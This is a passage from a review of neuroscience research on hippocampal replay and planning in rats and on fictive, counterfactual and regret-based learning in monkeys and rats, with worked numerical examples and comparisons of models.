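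Before a run, there is usually nothing surprising to pass back, so gains are small and need determines what is replayed. Need is highest where the rat is and along the route it usually takes. The theory also allows a replay to extend the previous one by a step and update every earlier action in the sequence using the result of that step. Extending a sequence forwards is therefore useful as long as the rat is likely to get that far.

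Mattar and Daw simulated a learner on a ten-step track and in a small walled field, with 20 replay steps at the start and end of every run. It learned faster than a learner that replayed at random. Without adjusting the model to fit the data, they also reproduced several findings from rats:

- **Direction.** In recordings by Diba and Buzsáki, 841 of 887 forward replays occurred before a run, and 395 of 464 reverse replays occurred after one.
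- **Reward size.** Ambrose and colleagues found that reverse replay became more common when the reward at one end of a track was four times as large, and less common when it disappeared. Forward replay hardly changed.
- **Danger.** Rats replay the path into a place where they have been shocked, then turn back. Learning to avoid a shock improves the next choice, so the gain is high.
- **Familiarity.** Replay becomes rarer as a track becomes familiar, because there are fewer errors left to correct. When it does occur, it is more likely to include places the rat visits often.

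The reward-size result is the most informative because it distinguishes the theory from prioritized sweeping. Prioritized sweeping predicts more replay when a reward disappears, because the surprise is large. But on a track with only one way to go, learning that the reward is gone can't improve the rat's choice, so the gain from replay is about zero.

Other findings fit the theory poorly. In the theory, replay serves the animal's current goals, but thirsty rats in Carey and colleagues' study mostly replayed paths to food, and rats in Gillespie and colleagues' study replayed maze arms that no longer gave reward. In Wimmer and colleagues' study, human volunteers who had just received their points favoured paths they had recently neglected, whereas the theory's need term favours places the learner is about to visit. The theory also predicts that learning reduces reverse replay more than forward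 replay, but in recordings the share of reverse replay stays roughly stable.

Antonov and colleagues (2022) offer a possible fix, which assumes that stored values fade unless something refreshes them. A thirsty rat keeps visiting the water arm, so its values for the food arm fade and become worth replaying. But the fading would take time, and in Carey's experiment replay had already shifted towards the unwanted arm before the first run of the day.

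A more basic problem is that the brain would have to know how a replay would change its choices before performing the replay. Mattar and Daw acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and meant their theory to show which replays would be best, not how the brain finds them.

The theory is incomplete even as a description of the best replays, because it scores each replay separately. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rat in the T-maze needs three simulated right turns to correct its choice, so the first has a gain of 0. The simulations avoid this problem by using a learning rate of 1.

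### A cheaper way to choose

The model in Diekmann and Cheng (2023), *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning*, doesn't need to know the effect of a replay in advance. Each stored experience e gets a rating that depends on the experience e₀ that the model has just replayed:

> R(e | e₀) = C(e) × D(e | e₀) × [1 − I(e)]

C is the strength of the experience, which grows with repetition and reward. D is its similarity to e₀, which depends on the walking distance between the two places, going around walls. I is inhibition, which is 1 just after the model replays the experience and then fades. The model picks the next experience at random, with higher-rated experiences more likely to be picked.

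Suppose replay has moved from place 4 to place 5, and the experiences at places 4 and 6 both have a strength of 10 and a similarity of 0.8. Place 4 still has an inhibition of 0.9, so its rating is 10 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.8, while the rating of place 6 is 8. Replay will probably continue to place 6. A much stronger experience far away, with a strength of 30 and a similarity of 0.01, has a rating of only 0.3. The model therefore produces continuous paths without calculating the value of any of them.

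Diekmann and Cheng tested the model on a track, in an open field and in a maze. The results depended on how it measured similarity. In one mode, the model selects experiences that ended where the current one began, so it nearly always replays backwards. It learned almost as fast as Mattar and Daw's model in this mode. In the other mode, it compares only starting places and can replay in either direction. This mode learned little faster than random replay, but only this mode reproduced the shortcuts that rats replay in a figure-eight maze.

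Diekmann and Cheng suggest that the brain switches between the modes, using the backward one more often when recent prediction errors are large. This helps explain why new places and larger rewards lead to reverse replay. But it gives the wrong prediction for Ambrose's rats, which replayed less in reverse after a reward disappeared. The model also does not explain why rats replay places they have not visited recently.

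Diekmann and Cheng also found a flaw in the code for Mattar and Daw's simulations. The code gave every replay step a tiny minimum gain, so that priorities never fell to zero, and added this minimum again for each step of a sequence. Longer sequences therefore scored higher even when the learner had nothing left to learn. When Diekmann and Cheng corrected this, the model produced fewer sequences during simulated sleep. The flaw doesn't affect the argument for reverse replay after a surprising reward, where real gains are large, but it weakens the theory's explanation of replay in familiar surroundings.

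### Rollouts that change activity

In the theories above that treat replay as learning, each replay changes a stored value, presumably by strengthening or weakening connections between neurons. This may be too slow to help with a choice seconds away. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) proposes that replay acts faster, by changing the ongoing activity of the prefrontal cortex.

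Their model is a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another and so can hold information in their activity. It moves through small mazes in which the walls and the hidden goal change every 20 seconds. At each step it either makes a move, which takes 400 milliseconds of simulated time, or performs a rollout of up to eight imagined moves, which takes 120 milliseconds. After a rollout, the network receives the imagined moves as input, along with a signal for whether they reached the goal. The researchers trained it on 8 million episodes and then fixed its connections, so any later improvement had to come from its activity.

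The network needed fewer moves to reach the goal when the researchers forced it to perform more rollouts before setting off. This benefit mostly disappeared when they withheld the results of the rollouts, so extra processing time alone can't explain it. The network was more likely to make the first imagined move after a rollout that reached the goal, and less likely to make it after one that failed.

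The researchers compared the network with 94 people doing the same task online. People thought for longer in situations where the network was more likely to perform a rollout, but the correlation was modest (0.19, or 0.07 after accounting for distance to the goal). The network also took millions of episodes to learn to plan, while the people needed only brief instructions.

Jensen and colleagues reanalysed Widloski and Foster's recordings of rats running around movable barriers. If a replay reached the home well without crossing a barrier, the rat's next move was more likely to match the replay's first step. When a rat replayed at least three times before a run home, the later replays were more likely to reach the home well than the first. The evidence for this difference was clear for the third replay (p = 0.009) and weaker for the second (p = 0.068).

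We would expect this if each replay improved the rat's plan, but there are other explanations. A rat might stop replaying once a replay succeeds, so any series of three would tend to begin with failures. Jensen and colleagues think this unlikely, because the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward in any case. The replays may also have reflected an intention to go home that grew stronger during the wait.

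The network samples its rollouts from its current policy, so they should mostly follow the actions it is already likely to take. Carey's rats instead mostly replayed the option they were less inclined to choose. Jensen and colleagues modelled only forward replay from the animal's position, and they accept that replay may also serve slower kinds of learning. Their theory is therefore better seen as an addition to Dyna than as a replacement for it.

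### Replay as plain memory

Another account explains replay without reinforcement learning or any calculation of value. It treats replay as memory retrieval guided by context, meaning a running record of what the animal has just experienced. While the rat runs, its brain links each place to the current context. At rest, one place comes to mind and brings back its context, which brings back another place, and so on. The places tend to return in order because neighbouring places share much of their context.

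This gives a simple explanation for the direction of replay on a track. Awake replay tends to start where the rat is resting. At the start of the track, every place linked to the rat's position came after it, so replay runs forwards. At the far end, every linked place came before it, so replay runs backwards. Diba and Buzsáki's result may therefore reflect only where the rat was sitting, which would make it weaker evidence for gain and need than it seemed.

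A computer model of this account, with the same settings in every simulation, also reproduces shortcuts, the decline of replay with familiarity, and the effects of reward size on reverse replay. It can even imitate reasoning about reward. In one simulation, the model learned six sequences that led from three starting items to two end items, and then one end item brought a reward. After rest, the model favoured the other sequences that led to the same end item, although it had never been trained on them with the reward. When people show this kind of preference, researchers usually take it as a sign that replay spreads value.

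The model can do this because it assumes that rewarding and novel events form stronger memories, and that items the animal has practised a lot become less likely to start a replay. The second assumption explains why rats replay the arm they visit less, the finding that the value-based theories handle worst, but nobody has identified the mechanism behind that assumption. The first assumption builds in an effect of reward that can instead be derived, using gain, from how useful a replay is. The model also matches only the general pattern of each result, and it explains what comes to mind during replay better than how a rat uses it to choose an arm.

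Ehsani and Cheng (2026), in *Online Preplay and Offline Replay Optimize Action Selection in a Closed-Loop Navigation Model*, used a more biologically realistic model, a network of spiking neurons in which background noise sets off bursts of activity that spread along the strongest connections. The bursts followed the route to a goal after the simulated animal had learned it, but wandered after the animal had foraged at random, as the replays of Stella's sleeping rats did. Nothing in the network selects what to replay, yet the different kinds of replay were still useful because they trained the connections that control the animal's movements. So even if a replay helps the animal, that is only weak evidence that the brain selected it for its usefulness.

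### Combining known parts

Every theory so far has treated replay as a path through states. *Replay and compositional computation* (2022) develops the broader idea that replay assembles familiar elements into new structures. An animal or person that knows how the parts of one problem fit together could put new parts into the same arrangement and work out something it has never experienced.

The most relevant experiment, by Yunzhe Liu and colleagues (2019), was done with people. Two sequences of pictures had a true order, X1 to X4 and Y1 to Y4, but the volunteers saw them scrambled, as X1 X2 Y1 Y2, then X2 X3 Y2 Y3, then X3 X4 Y3 Y4. While they rested afterwards, their brain activity showed more evidence of the true order than of the order they had seen.

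This apparent use of a rule to rearrange experience could instead come from a memory that joins neighbouring items, because each link in the true order appeared somewhere in the scrambled sequences (X1 to X2 in the first, X2 to X3 in the second and X3 to X4 in the third). The context model, which has no rule, also replayed the true order more often after the same training. A better test would leave out one of these links, so that a person could fill the gap by applying a rule but not by joining neighbouring items.

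The same doubt applies to the shortcut that rats replay in the figure-eight maze. No replay experiment has yet shown rats fitting new elements into an old structure.

### Planning without a sequence

The prefrontal cortex might also plan without simulating steps one at a time. In recordings from mice and monkeys that had to carry out a memorised series of actions, different groups of prefrontal neurons represented different steps, and all the groups were active at once. One recent model, the spacetime attractor, uses this arrangement to plan.

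In the model, each neuron represents being in a certain place after a certain number of moves. Two neurons excite each other if an animal could get from one place to the other in the time between them, and inhibit each other if they represent different places at the same moment. Given the animal's current position and the reward expected in each place, the network settles into a pattern of activity that represents a whole path. This is called planning as inference, because the network infers the most suitable future from partial information, much as the visual system infers a shape from a few visible edges.

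Suppose the rat in the T-maze is one step before the junction. The neurons for "here now" represent the stem, and those for "one move from now" represent the junction. The neurons for "two moves from now" receive a stronger reward signal for the right end, which has 4 pellets, than for the left end, which has 1. The right end wins the competition, and the activity settles into the pattern stem, junction, right end, so the rat can turn right without replay.

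The spacetime attractor coped with goals that stayed in one place, changed between trials or moved during a trial. Two simpler learners were more limited. Temporal-difference learning coped only when the goal stayed in one place. A successor representation also coped when the goal changed between trials, but not when it moved during a trial. Ordinary recurrent networks trained on such problems developed the same arrangement as the spacetime attractor by themselves.

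The model is still a proposal, because the evidence for it in animals comes from remembering sequences, not planning new ones. It also needs a separate set of neurons for every future step, so planning ten moves ahead over 100 places requires 1,000 combinations of place and step, and the connections between neurons must already match the maze. But if the model is even partly right, replay's failure to predict a rat's next choice is only weak evidence that the rat didn't plan it.

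### Four replay policies in six rats

Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, tested several ways of prioritising replay against the behaviour of six rats. The rats foraged for sugar water in a maze with three arms, which gave a reward on 75%, 50% and 25% of visits. A rat got nothing if it returned to the arm it had just visited. After 15 daily sessions, the researchers raised the best arm's reward rate and lowered the worst arm's, and for the last two sessions they swapped the two arms' rates.

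Most earlier experiments couldn't separate the effects of reward and surprise, because large rewards were usually also surprising. Here, a rat that knew the maze should have been much more surprised by a reward in the worst arm than by the same reward in the best arm.

The researchers fitted a Q-learning model to each rat's choices, then added between 1 and 100 replays after each session. They compared four ways of picking what to replay:

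| What the model replayed | Better than no replay? |
|---|---|
| Any experienced choice, at random | No |
| Choices with high stored values, more often | No |
| The choice with the largest recent prediction error | Yes |
| Choices in proportion to their recent prediction errors | Slightly, but not significantly |

The third policy improved the fit even with a single replay between sessions. It fit four of the rats best, and the fourth policy fit the other two best.

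The two error-based policies had five adjustable settings, compared with three for the model without replay and four for the others, so they had more freedom to fit the data. To control for this, Roscow and colleagues shuffled the order of each rat's trials. None of the policies improved the fit to the shuffled data, so the advantage seems to come from how the rats learned over time and not just from the extra settings. However, the sample was small (six rats), and the researchers inferred replay only from the rats' choices.

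Neurons were recorded in three other rats on the same task. Within the ventral striatum, the pairs of neurons that reactivated together most strongly during rest had also been active together after a less expected reward, which supports the behavioural result. But pairs of one hippocampal and one striatal neuron had been most active on the way to the arm most likely to give a reward. Their activity seemed to reflect how much reward the rat expected, not how surprised it was. The surprise signal may therefore guide reactivation in the striatum more than it guides hippocampal replay.

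The study is good evidence that surprise matters more than reward alone, but it did not test gain times need. Its error-based policies treat good and bad surprises alike, as prioritized sweeping does, so they do not easily explain Ambrose's finding that reverse replay fell when a reward disappeared. Roscow and colleagues point out that when the reward returned, reverse replay became more common at that end than at the unchanged end, although the rewards were now equal. Replay may therefore respond more to good surprises than to bad ones.

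### Experiments that could separate the theories

Differences in gain, meaning how much an update improves later choices, could reconcile these findings. Learning from a worse-than-expected outcome could improve the choices of Roscow's rats, which could switch to another arm, but not those of Ambrose's rats, which ran on a track with only one way to go. An experiment could compare the two situations directly.

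Suppose the left end of a maze has been giving a rat 1 pellet and suddenly gives nothing. One version of the maze has no other arm. In the other, the right arm gives half a pellet on average, which makes the right turn worth 0.45 at the junction. The prediction error at the left end is −1 in both versions. With a learning rate of 1, replaying the left turn has a gain of 0 in the first version and 0.45 in the second, because it makes the rat switch arms.

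| Theory | Reverse replay with no other arm | Reverse replay with another arm |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, good or bad | more | more |
| Gain times need | less | more |
| Context-driven memory | less | less |

The context model predicts less replay in both versions because an empty feeder makes a weaker memory than a full one. But a loss might also be memorable, so the researchers would need to set the model's parameters using other data first.

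Recording from several brain areas at once could show what a replay changes. According to Mattar and Daw's theory, replaying the right arm should change the value that neurons in the striatum encode for that arm, and the change should last until the next day. In Jensen's network, the replay should shift prefrontal activity within the same pause, towards the replayed move if the path was better than expected and away from it if it was worse. The shift need not outlast that activity. If the spacetime attractor model is correct, the prefrontal cortex should represent all the steps of the coming route at once, even when no replay came before the run.

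Diekmann and Cheng's model predicts that place cells will be harder to excite just after they take part in a replay, because in the model this inhibition keeps the sequence moving to new places. Researchers could test this prediction in the hippocampus alone.

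## Do monkeys learn from the outcomes of options they did not choose?

Animals can learn from actions they are not taking through replay. Fictive learning, which uses the visible outcomes of options the animal did not choose, is simpler and needs no internal model. People clearly learn this way. According to Platt and Hayden (2011), in *Learning*, there had until recently been no experimental evidence that other animals did, so fictive learning might have depended on uniquely human brain mechanisms.

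### Eight squares and one choice

Hayden, Pearson and Platt (2009), in *Fictive reward signals in the anterior cingulate cortex*, looked for that evidence in macaque monkeys. A monkey chose one of eight identical white squares arranged in a circle, each hiding an amount of juice. Before the monkey received any juice, a display showed the amount behind every square. During the task, the researchers recorded from single neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, the region that in mice represented which state an action would lead to.

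Many of the neurons responded both to the juice the monkey was about to get and to the juice it had missed. Nearly all of these encoded both in the same way, so a neuron that fired more for a larger reward also fired more for a larger missed reward.

This code is convenient for a learner that corrects every option in the same way. But the neurons seldom linked a missed reward to a particular action, so their firing could indicate that a good reward had been available without indicating which action would have earned it. A signal about missed reward also does not guarantee learning. When people play a simulated stock market, activity in part of the striatum follows the difference between what they won and what they could have won. Platt and Hayden mention that smokers also have this signal, but that it does not influence their next choices.

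Abe and Lee (2011) point out in *Distributed coding of actual and hypothetical outcomes* that cingulate activity after the display tended to predict what the monkeys did next. Their own experiment measured how much monkeys learn from actual outcomes and from hypothetical ones.

### Rock, paper, scissors against a computer

Abe and Lee trained three macaques to play rock-paper-scissors. Three green targets stood for the three moves, and the monkey chose by looking at one. Half a second later, all three changed colour to show what each move was worth on that trial. A win earned 2 drops of juice with rock, 3 with paper and 4 with scissors. A tie earned 1 drop and a loss earned none. The targets swapped roles every 50 to 100 trials, so the monkeys had to keep relearning which target stood for which move.

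The computer searched each monkey's past choices for patterns and exploited any it found. The monkey's best defence is to choose at random, playing rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. This earns 1.25 drops on average whatever the computer does. If the computer plays paper, for example, the average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25.

To describe the monkeys' choices, Abe and Lee used a hybrid model that corrects the value of every move x after every trial, with one learning rate for the chosen move and another for the rest:

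> chosen move: Q(x) ← Q(x) + α_A [ R(x) − Q(x) ]
>
> unchosen moves: Q(x) ← Q(x) + α_H [ R(x) − Q(x) ]

R(x) is the payoff the screen shows for move x. The subscripts A and H stand for "actual" and "hypothetical". If α_H is zero, this is ordinary model-free learning. If α_H equals α_A, the learner learns from a missed reward exactly as it does from a received one.

Suppose the values of all three moves start at 1.25, α_A is 0.4 and α_H is 0.2. The monkey plays rock, the computer plays paper, and the monkey gets nothing.

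| Move | Payoff shown | New value, hybrid learner | New value, model-free learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (chosen) | 0 | 1.25 + 0.4 × (0 − 1.25) = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Paper | 1 | 1.25 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.25) = 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Scissors | 4 | 1.25 + 0.2 × (4 − 1.25) = 1.80 | 1.25 |

Both learners now avoid rock. The model-free learner has no preference between the other two moves, while the hybrid learner prefers scissors, the move that would have won.

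All three monkeys behaved like the hybrid learner. After a loss or a tie, they were more likely to choose the move that would have won than the other unchosen move. The learning rates for chosen and unchosen outcomes were both reliably above zero, and the rate for unchosen outcomes was smaller. In more than 95% of each monkey's sessions, a model that learned from unchosen outcomes fit better than one that did not.

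Learning from missed payoffs made no measurable difference to how much juice the monkeys earned. Two of them earned less in sessions where received payoffs influenced them more, because the computer exploited patterns in their choices. The monkeys therefore probably did not adopt fictive learning, or learning from missed payoffs, as a strategy for this game. They seem to learn this way whenever they can see what the other options would have paid.

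*Neural signature of fictive learning signals in a sequential investment task* (2007), the original stock-market study, uses "fictive error" in another sense, for the difference between the reward a person got and the reward they could have got. In the trial above, that difference is 4 drops. The error in the update rule is the missed payoff minus the stored value of the same move, which is 4 − 1.25 = 2.75. If the monkey had already valued scissors at 4, the update-rule error would be zero because there was nothing left to learn, but the reward difference would still be 4. The reward difference is closer to what people call regret, which researchers have also looked for in rats.

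### Which neurons link a missed payoff to an action

To apply the update rule, a brain has to credit each payoff to the right move. A monkey that credited the 4 drops to rock would repeat its mistake. Abe and Lee recorded from two parts of the prefrontal cortex, the dorsolateral part (on the upper side) and the orbitofrontal cortex, while the monkeys looked at the payoffs.

| Neurons whose firing depended on | Dorsolateral (308 neurons) | Orbitofrontal (201 neurons) |
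|---|---|---|
| the payoff received | 41.2% | 45.3% |
| the payoff the winning move would have given | 21.4% | 16.9% |
| that missed payoff, differently for different targets | 17.2% | 8.0% |

About 5% of neurons would pass the test by chance, and the orbitofrontal figure in the last row is barely above that. The dorsolateral figure is more than twice as high, so the dorsolateral region is the better candidate for linking missed payoffs to actions.

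Because the payoffs appeared as colours, a neuron might only be responding to a colour in a certain place relative to the monkey's gaze. Abe and Lee checked this in the dorsolateral neurons that seemed to code missed payoffs for particular targets. These neurons responded similarly to a given target's payoff whichever of the other two targets the monkey was looking at (a correlation of 0.38). Their responses to the payoffs of two different targets, while the monkey looked at the third, were uncorrelated (−0.04). A purely visual response should have given similar correlations in both comparisons, because the angles between targets were the same.

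The evidence linking these neurons to learning is weaker. After Abe and Lee accounted for the payoffs, activity during the display predicted the next choice in only 4.9% of dorsolateral and 6.5% of orbitofrontal neurons, about what chance would produce. They suggest this is because nothing in the game indicated the best next move. The neurons carried the information the update rule needs, but the experiment can't show that the monkeys' learning depended on them.

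### Why the display matters

Abe and Lee describe learning from unchosen outcomes as more like model-based than model-free learning, and they discuss it alongside mental simulation. By this report's definitions it is neither model-based learning nor simulation, because the update uses the R(x) shown on the screen. Abe and Lee note that visual cues indicated the unchosen outcomes. The monkey only has to know that a colour on a target stands for an amount of juice from that target, which it learned in training.

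The same objection applies when the animal does not see the outcome of the unchosen option but could infer it. If exactly one of two rules is rewarded at any time, a failure with one means that the other would have worked. An animal can learn a fixed response of switching after a failure without representing the outcome the other rule would have produced.

The game would have tested inference if the two unchosen targets had stayed green. The payoff a monkey receives reveals the computer's move: if the monkey plays rock and gets nothing, the computer must have played paper, so scissors would have won 4. In that case, a monkey could have preferred scissors on the next trial only by working this out or by memorising a response to each result. It would have had little time to memorise them, because the targets swapped roles every 50 to 100 trials. Counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm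 that learns games such as poker, calculates missed payoffs from the rules in this way.

### Exploring less when the information is free

Expecting to see unchosen outcomes can also change how an animal chooses. An animal that learns only about the option it takes sometimes has to try a worse-looking option to find out whether it is actually better. Jahn, Grohn and colleagues (2023), in *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration*, tested whether monkeys try such options only when it is useful.

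Three macaques chose between a left and a right option, each paying 0 to 10 drops with its own average. Before choosing, a monkey saw four sample payoffs, either two from each option or three from one and one from the other. It then made either one or four choices between the same pair, and the screen showed how many. In some sessions the monkey saw only the payoff of the option it chose, and in others it saw both payoffs.

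Suppose the left option's samples are 5, 6 and 7 drops and the right option's only sample is 4. With one choice to make, the monkey should choose left. With four choices, it may be worth trying the right option once, because the single sample could have been unlucky and the monkey would have three more choices in which to benefit. But if the screen always shows both payoffs, the monkey can choose left and still learn about the right option.

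The monkeys' first choices fit this reasoning. When they saw only the chosen payoff, they relied less on the samples at the start of a four-choice sequence than before a single choice (p = 0.016). When they saw both payoffs, sequence length had no significant effect on this reliance (p = 0.66). These separate tests are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two effects would be, but the monkeys also relied on the samples more overall when they saw both payoffs.

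The monkeys explored less cleverly than people, who tend to explore by picking the option they know less about. The monkeys only became less consistent in choosing the option that seemed better, and on the whole they avoided the one with fewer samples.

Trial and error could explain this result, although it looks like a more promising sign of an internal model than the rock-paper-scissors result because the monkeys adjusted their first choice to information they had not yet received. They had months of training, and the type of feedback stayed the same for 6 to 10 sessions in a row. They could have learned from experience that passing over the better-looking option sometimes leads to more reward in long sequences with partial feedback and never does otherwise.

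When the monkeys could see the payoffs of options they had not chosen, they used them in later choices. Brain imaging from those sessions showed prediction errors for both chosen and unchosen payoffs in the central and medial orbitofrontal cortex. Activity there fell as a payoff rose relative to what the monkey should have expected, which is the quantity R(x) − Q(x) in the update rule. Monkeys made more use of the unchosen payoffs in sessions where the medial signal was stronger, though this relationship was modest (p = 0.045 on a one-sided test).

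### Remembering an option that is off the screen

In Fouragnan, Chau and colleagues (2019), four macaques learned about three symbols, each of which gave juice with its own probability. These probabilities changed during a session. Only two of the symbols appeared on each trial, and the monkey saw whether its choice produced juice but got no information about the other two.

When the missing symbol returned, the monkeys' choices depended on its earlier value. A model in which that value stayed constant during the symbol's absence fitted better than models in which it faded. For example, suppose a monkey values symbol C at 0.7, then spends several trials choosing between A, at 0.6, and B, at 0.4. If its value for C faded to 0.5, it would prefer A when C returned, but the monkeys behaved as if C were still worth 0.7.

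Brain imaging linked two regions to these remembered values. Hippocampal activity followed the value of the missing symbol more closely when the monkey would go on to make the right decision about that symbol on a later trial, whether by choosing or rejecting it. The values of the two symbols on the screen had no detectable effect there. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex reflected the value of the better of the two options the monkey had not taken, and it predicted whether the monkey would switch to that option. The lateral prefrontal cortex also represented the alternatives, but its activity did not predict switches.

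The researchers then disrupted the anterior cingulate cortex in two of the monkeys by aiming 40 seconds of focused ultrasound at it just before a session. Each monkey did nine such sessions and nine without ultrasound. After ultrasound, the value of the better alternative had less influence on whether the monkeys switched to it (p = 0.04). Ultrasound also made them less likely to choose one symbol, usually the best in the first part of the session, if it had been missing on the previous trial, but not if they had just chosen it. Ultrasound aimed at the lateral orbitofrontal cortex had no such effect on switching, which makes a general disturbance unlikely. However, the evidence comes from two animals, and the main effects are close to the limit of significance.

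This experiment avoids the first half of the objection, since the monkeys never saw what reward an untaken option would have given. But it does so by testing an easier ability. Fouragnan and colleagues use "counterfactual" for an option that an animal is not taking now but might take later. To handle such an option well, a monkey only has to remember its value, which ordinary Q-learning does automatically. The hippocampal activity is therefore evidence of a remembered value, not of a simulated outcome.

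### The rule a monkey is not using

*Transient frontopolar cortex stimulation induces prolonged disruption to counterfactual processing* (Ainsworth, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the alternatives were rules. Two macaques saw a coloured shape with three others around it. One of the three matched it in colour, one in shape, and one in neither. Only one rule, matching by colour or matching by shape, earned a reward at a time, and the rules swapped without warning once the monkey had got 85% of 20 consecutive trials right.

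The monkeys almost never chose the shape that matched neither rule. But even when they had clearly found the current rule, they occasionally tried the other one. A model that updated the values of both rules on every trial predicted these lapses better than one that updated only the rule in use. Models in which the lapses came from forgetting or distraction did no better than this simpler model.

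In the best-fitting model, a reward for matching colour raises the value of the shape rule, though more slowly than the value of the colour rule. This is surprising because the rules are opposites. A reward for matching colour means that matching shape would have failed, so the value of the shape rule should fall. Suppose the shape rule starts at 0.1 and its learning rate is 0.1. After ten rewards for matching colour, its value would be 0.03 for a learner that inferred the missed outcomes and 0.69 for one that moved both values towards the reward.

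What Ainsworth and colleagues call the value of the counterfactual rule is therefore closer to an expectation that the rule will soon be worth trying. It is not an estimate of the reward that rule would have brought on the last trial. The expectation is sensible in this task because a run of successes triggers the swap, and the monkeys had enough training to learn this by trial and error.

The frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, seems to contribute to this. Electrodes there recorded bursts of rhythmic activity, mostly 400 to 600 milliseconds after a choice. The strength of these bursts varied with the value of the unused rule, but the researchers found no such relationship for the rule in use.

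They then passed a brief train of electrical pulses through the electrodes on a single trial, usually eight to ten trials before a swap. Three trials before the swap, the monkeys had a 5% chance of trying the unused rule after stimulation, compared with 17% in blocks without it. After the swap, stimulation also made them slower to give up the old rule. Five trials in, they still followed it 38% of the time, compared with 16% without stimulation.

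The reduction in exploration is the firmer result, because pulses delivered at irregular intervals did not cause it. The monkeys' errors after the swap, however, were not significantly fewer with irregular pulses than with regular ones. The experiment is good evidence that frontopolar activity affects how often a monkey tests an alternative, but it is not evidence that the monkey works out what the alternative would have brought.

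### Five pictures whose values reverse

Oyama, Majima and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior*, separated learning by experience from learning by inference. Two macaques chose between pairs drawn from five pictures worth 1 to 5 drops of juice. From time to time the order of values reversed:

| Picture | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
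| Drops before the reversal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Drops after the reversal | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In one version of the task, the monkeys saw five new pictures in each session, and the values reversed once. In the other, they saw the same five pictures throughout the experiments, and the values reversed several times a session.

Suppose a monkey in the second version picks E over D, expecting 5 drops, and gets 1. The next trial offers B and C, neither of which it has chosen since the reversal. A model-free learner still values C at 3 and B at 2, so it picks C. A learner that has inferred the reversal picks B, which is now worth 4.

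On the first trial after a reversal, the two monkeys chose the better picture only 19.6% and 17.7% of the time, as expected if they were still following the old values. When the next trial offered two other pictures, they chose the better one 72.2% and 59.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the second monkey's inference was far from reliable, but neither monkey was still following the old values.

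When Oyama and colleagues silenced the orbitofrontal cortex with a drug, the monkeys adjusted more slowly to reversals of both new and familiar pictures. When they silenced only its connections to the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, the monkeys adjusted more slowly to reversals of new pictures but normally to reversals of familiar ones. When they silenced only its connections to the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, the monkeys were slower with familiar pictures but normal with new ones, and they did worse on trials that required inference. Learning from experience and inferring a value therefore depend on partly separate connections, at least in these two animals.

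Of the six experiments, this one comes closest to avoiding the objection. The monkeys acted on B's new value even though no display had shown it to them and they had not chosen B since the reversal. If they had relied on remembering B's last value, which was enough in Fouragnan's task, they would have chosen the wrong picture.

The result does not entirely rule out learning without simulation, because the familiar pictures only ever had two sets of values, each the reverse of the other. The model that best fitted the monkeys' behavior stores both sets and switches between them when a reward is surprising. It can assign a value to B without simulating a choice of B, like the hidden-state learner that Akam and colleagues simulated on the two-step task.

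The sessions with new pictures suggest that the monkeys relied on stored sets of values. The values in these sessions reversed in the same way, so a monkey that had understood the general rule could have worked out most of the new values after one unexpected outcome. The monkeys took 30 to 50 trials. This was faster than the 80 to 90 trials they had needed to learn the original values, so they may have known that some change was coming. But they inferred the new values within a few trials only when they had seen both sets many times before.

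## Can an animal represent what would have happened had it acted differently?

The monkeys that learned from missed payoffs either saw those payoffs on a screen or could use values they had stored earlier. But counterfactual reasoning in the strict sense requires an animal to represent an outcome it was not shown, which would have followed from an action it did not take.

Researchers usually test for this ability by looking for regret, which economists distinguish from disappointment. A person is disappointed when an outcome is worse than expected. They feel regret when their own choice also caused that outcome and another choice would have turned out better. An experimenter can therefore keep the bad outcome the same, vary whether the animal's own mistake led to it, and see whether the animal reacts differently.

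### Skipping a good offer

*Mice learn to avoid regret* (Sweis, Thomas and Redish, 2018) credits a 2014 experiment by Adam Steiner and David Redish with the first evidence of regret in rodents. In their task, called Restaurant Row, four rats ran around a ring about a metre across. Four spokes led off it to feeders with cherry, banana, chocolate or unflavoured pellets. When a rat reached a spoke, the pitch of a tone indicated how long it would have to wait for food there, from 1 second up to 30 or 45. The rat could wait or run on to the next spoke. It had one hour a day to earn all its food, so waiting at one feeder used up time it could have spent at another.

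Each rat had a fairly steady limit for each flavour. Suppose a rat will usually wait up to 18 seconds for either cherry or banana. If it skips cherry at 8 seconds and then finds that banana will take 25, it has made a mistake by its own standards. Steiner and Redish compared such cases with two kinds of control:

| Case | Cherry offer | What the rat does | Next offer, banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 8 seconds | skips | 25 seconds |
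| Same offers | 8 seconds | waits and eats | 25 seconds |
| Same actions | 25 seconds | skips | 25 seconds |

The banana offer is equally poor in all three cases, but the first is the only one in which the rat would have done better by acting differently at the cherry spoke.

In the regret cases, the rats tended to stop and look back towards the spoke they had just passed, while in the controls they looked at the current spoke or the next one. They were also more likely to wait out the poor offer in the regret cases than in controls with the same offers (P = 0.01), and perhaps more likely than in controls with the same actions (P = 0.06). When the food came, they spent about 15 seconds on it instead of the usual 25.

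Steiner and Redish recorded 951 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex and 633 in the ventral striatum. They trained one decoder on the activity that followed a rat's arrival at each spoke, and another on the activity that followed food. In the regret cases, activity in both regions resembled the activity for arrival at the skipped spoke, but it resembled the activity for that spoke's food only weakly, and not significantly. Steiner and Redish point out that people also report regretting what they did more than what they missed. But if the rat had waited, it would have eaten cherry pellets, and the recordings contain little sign that it represented them.

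### Other reasons to look back

Memory of the last option probably explains part of this effect, since a rat that has skipped a spoke was there only seconds ago. In the same-actions control, where the rat had also just skipped, activity resembled the pattern for the previous spoke, but no more than the pattern for the current one. Some of the rest could come from what the rat sees when it looks back, because a rat facing the cherry spoke sees much of what it saw on arriving there. This would not explain why the rat looked back.

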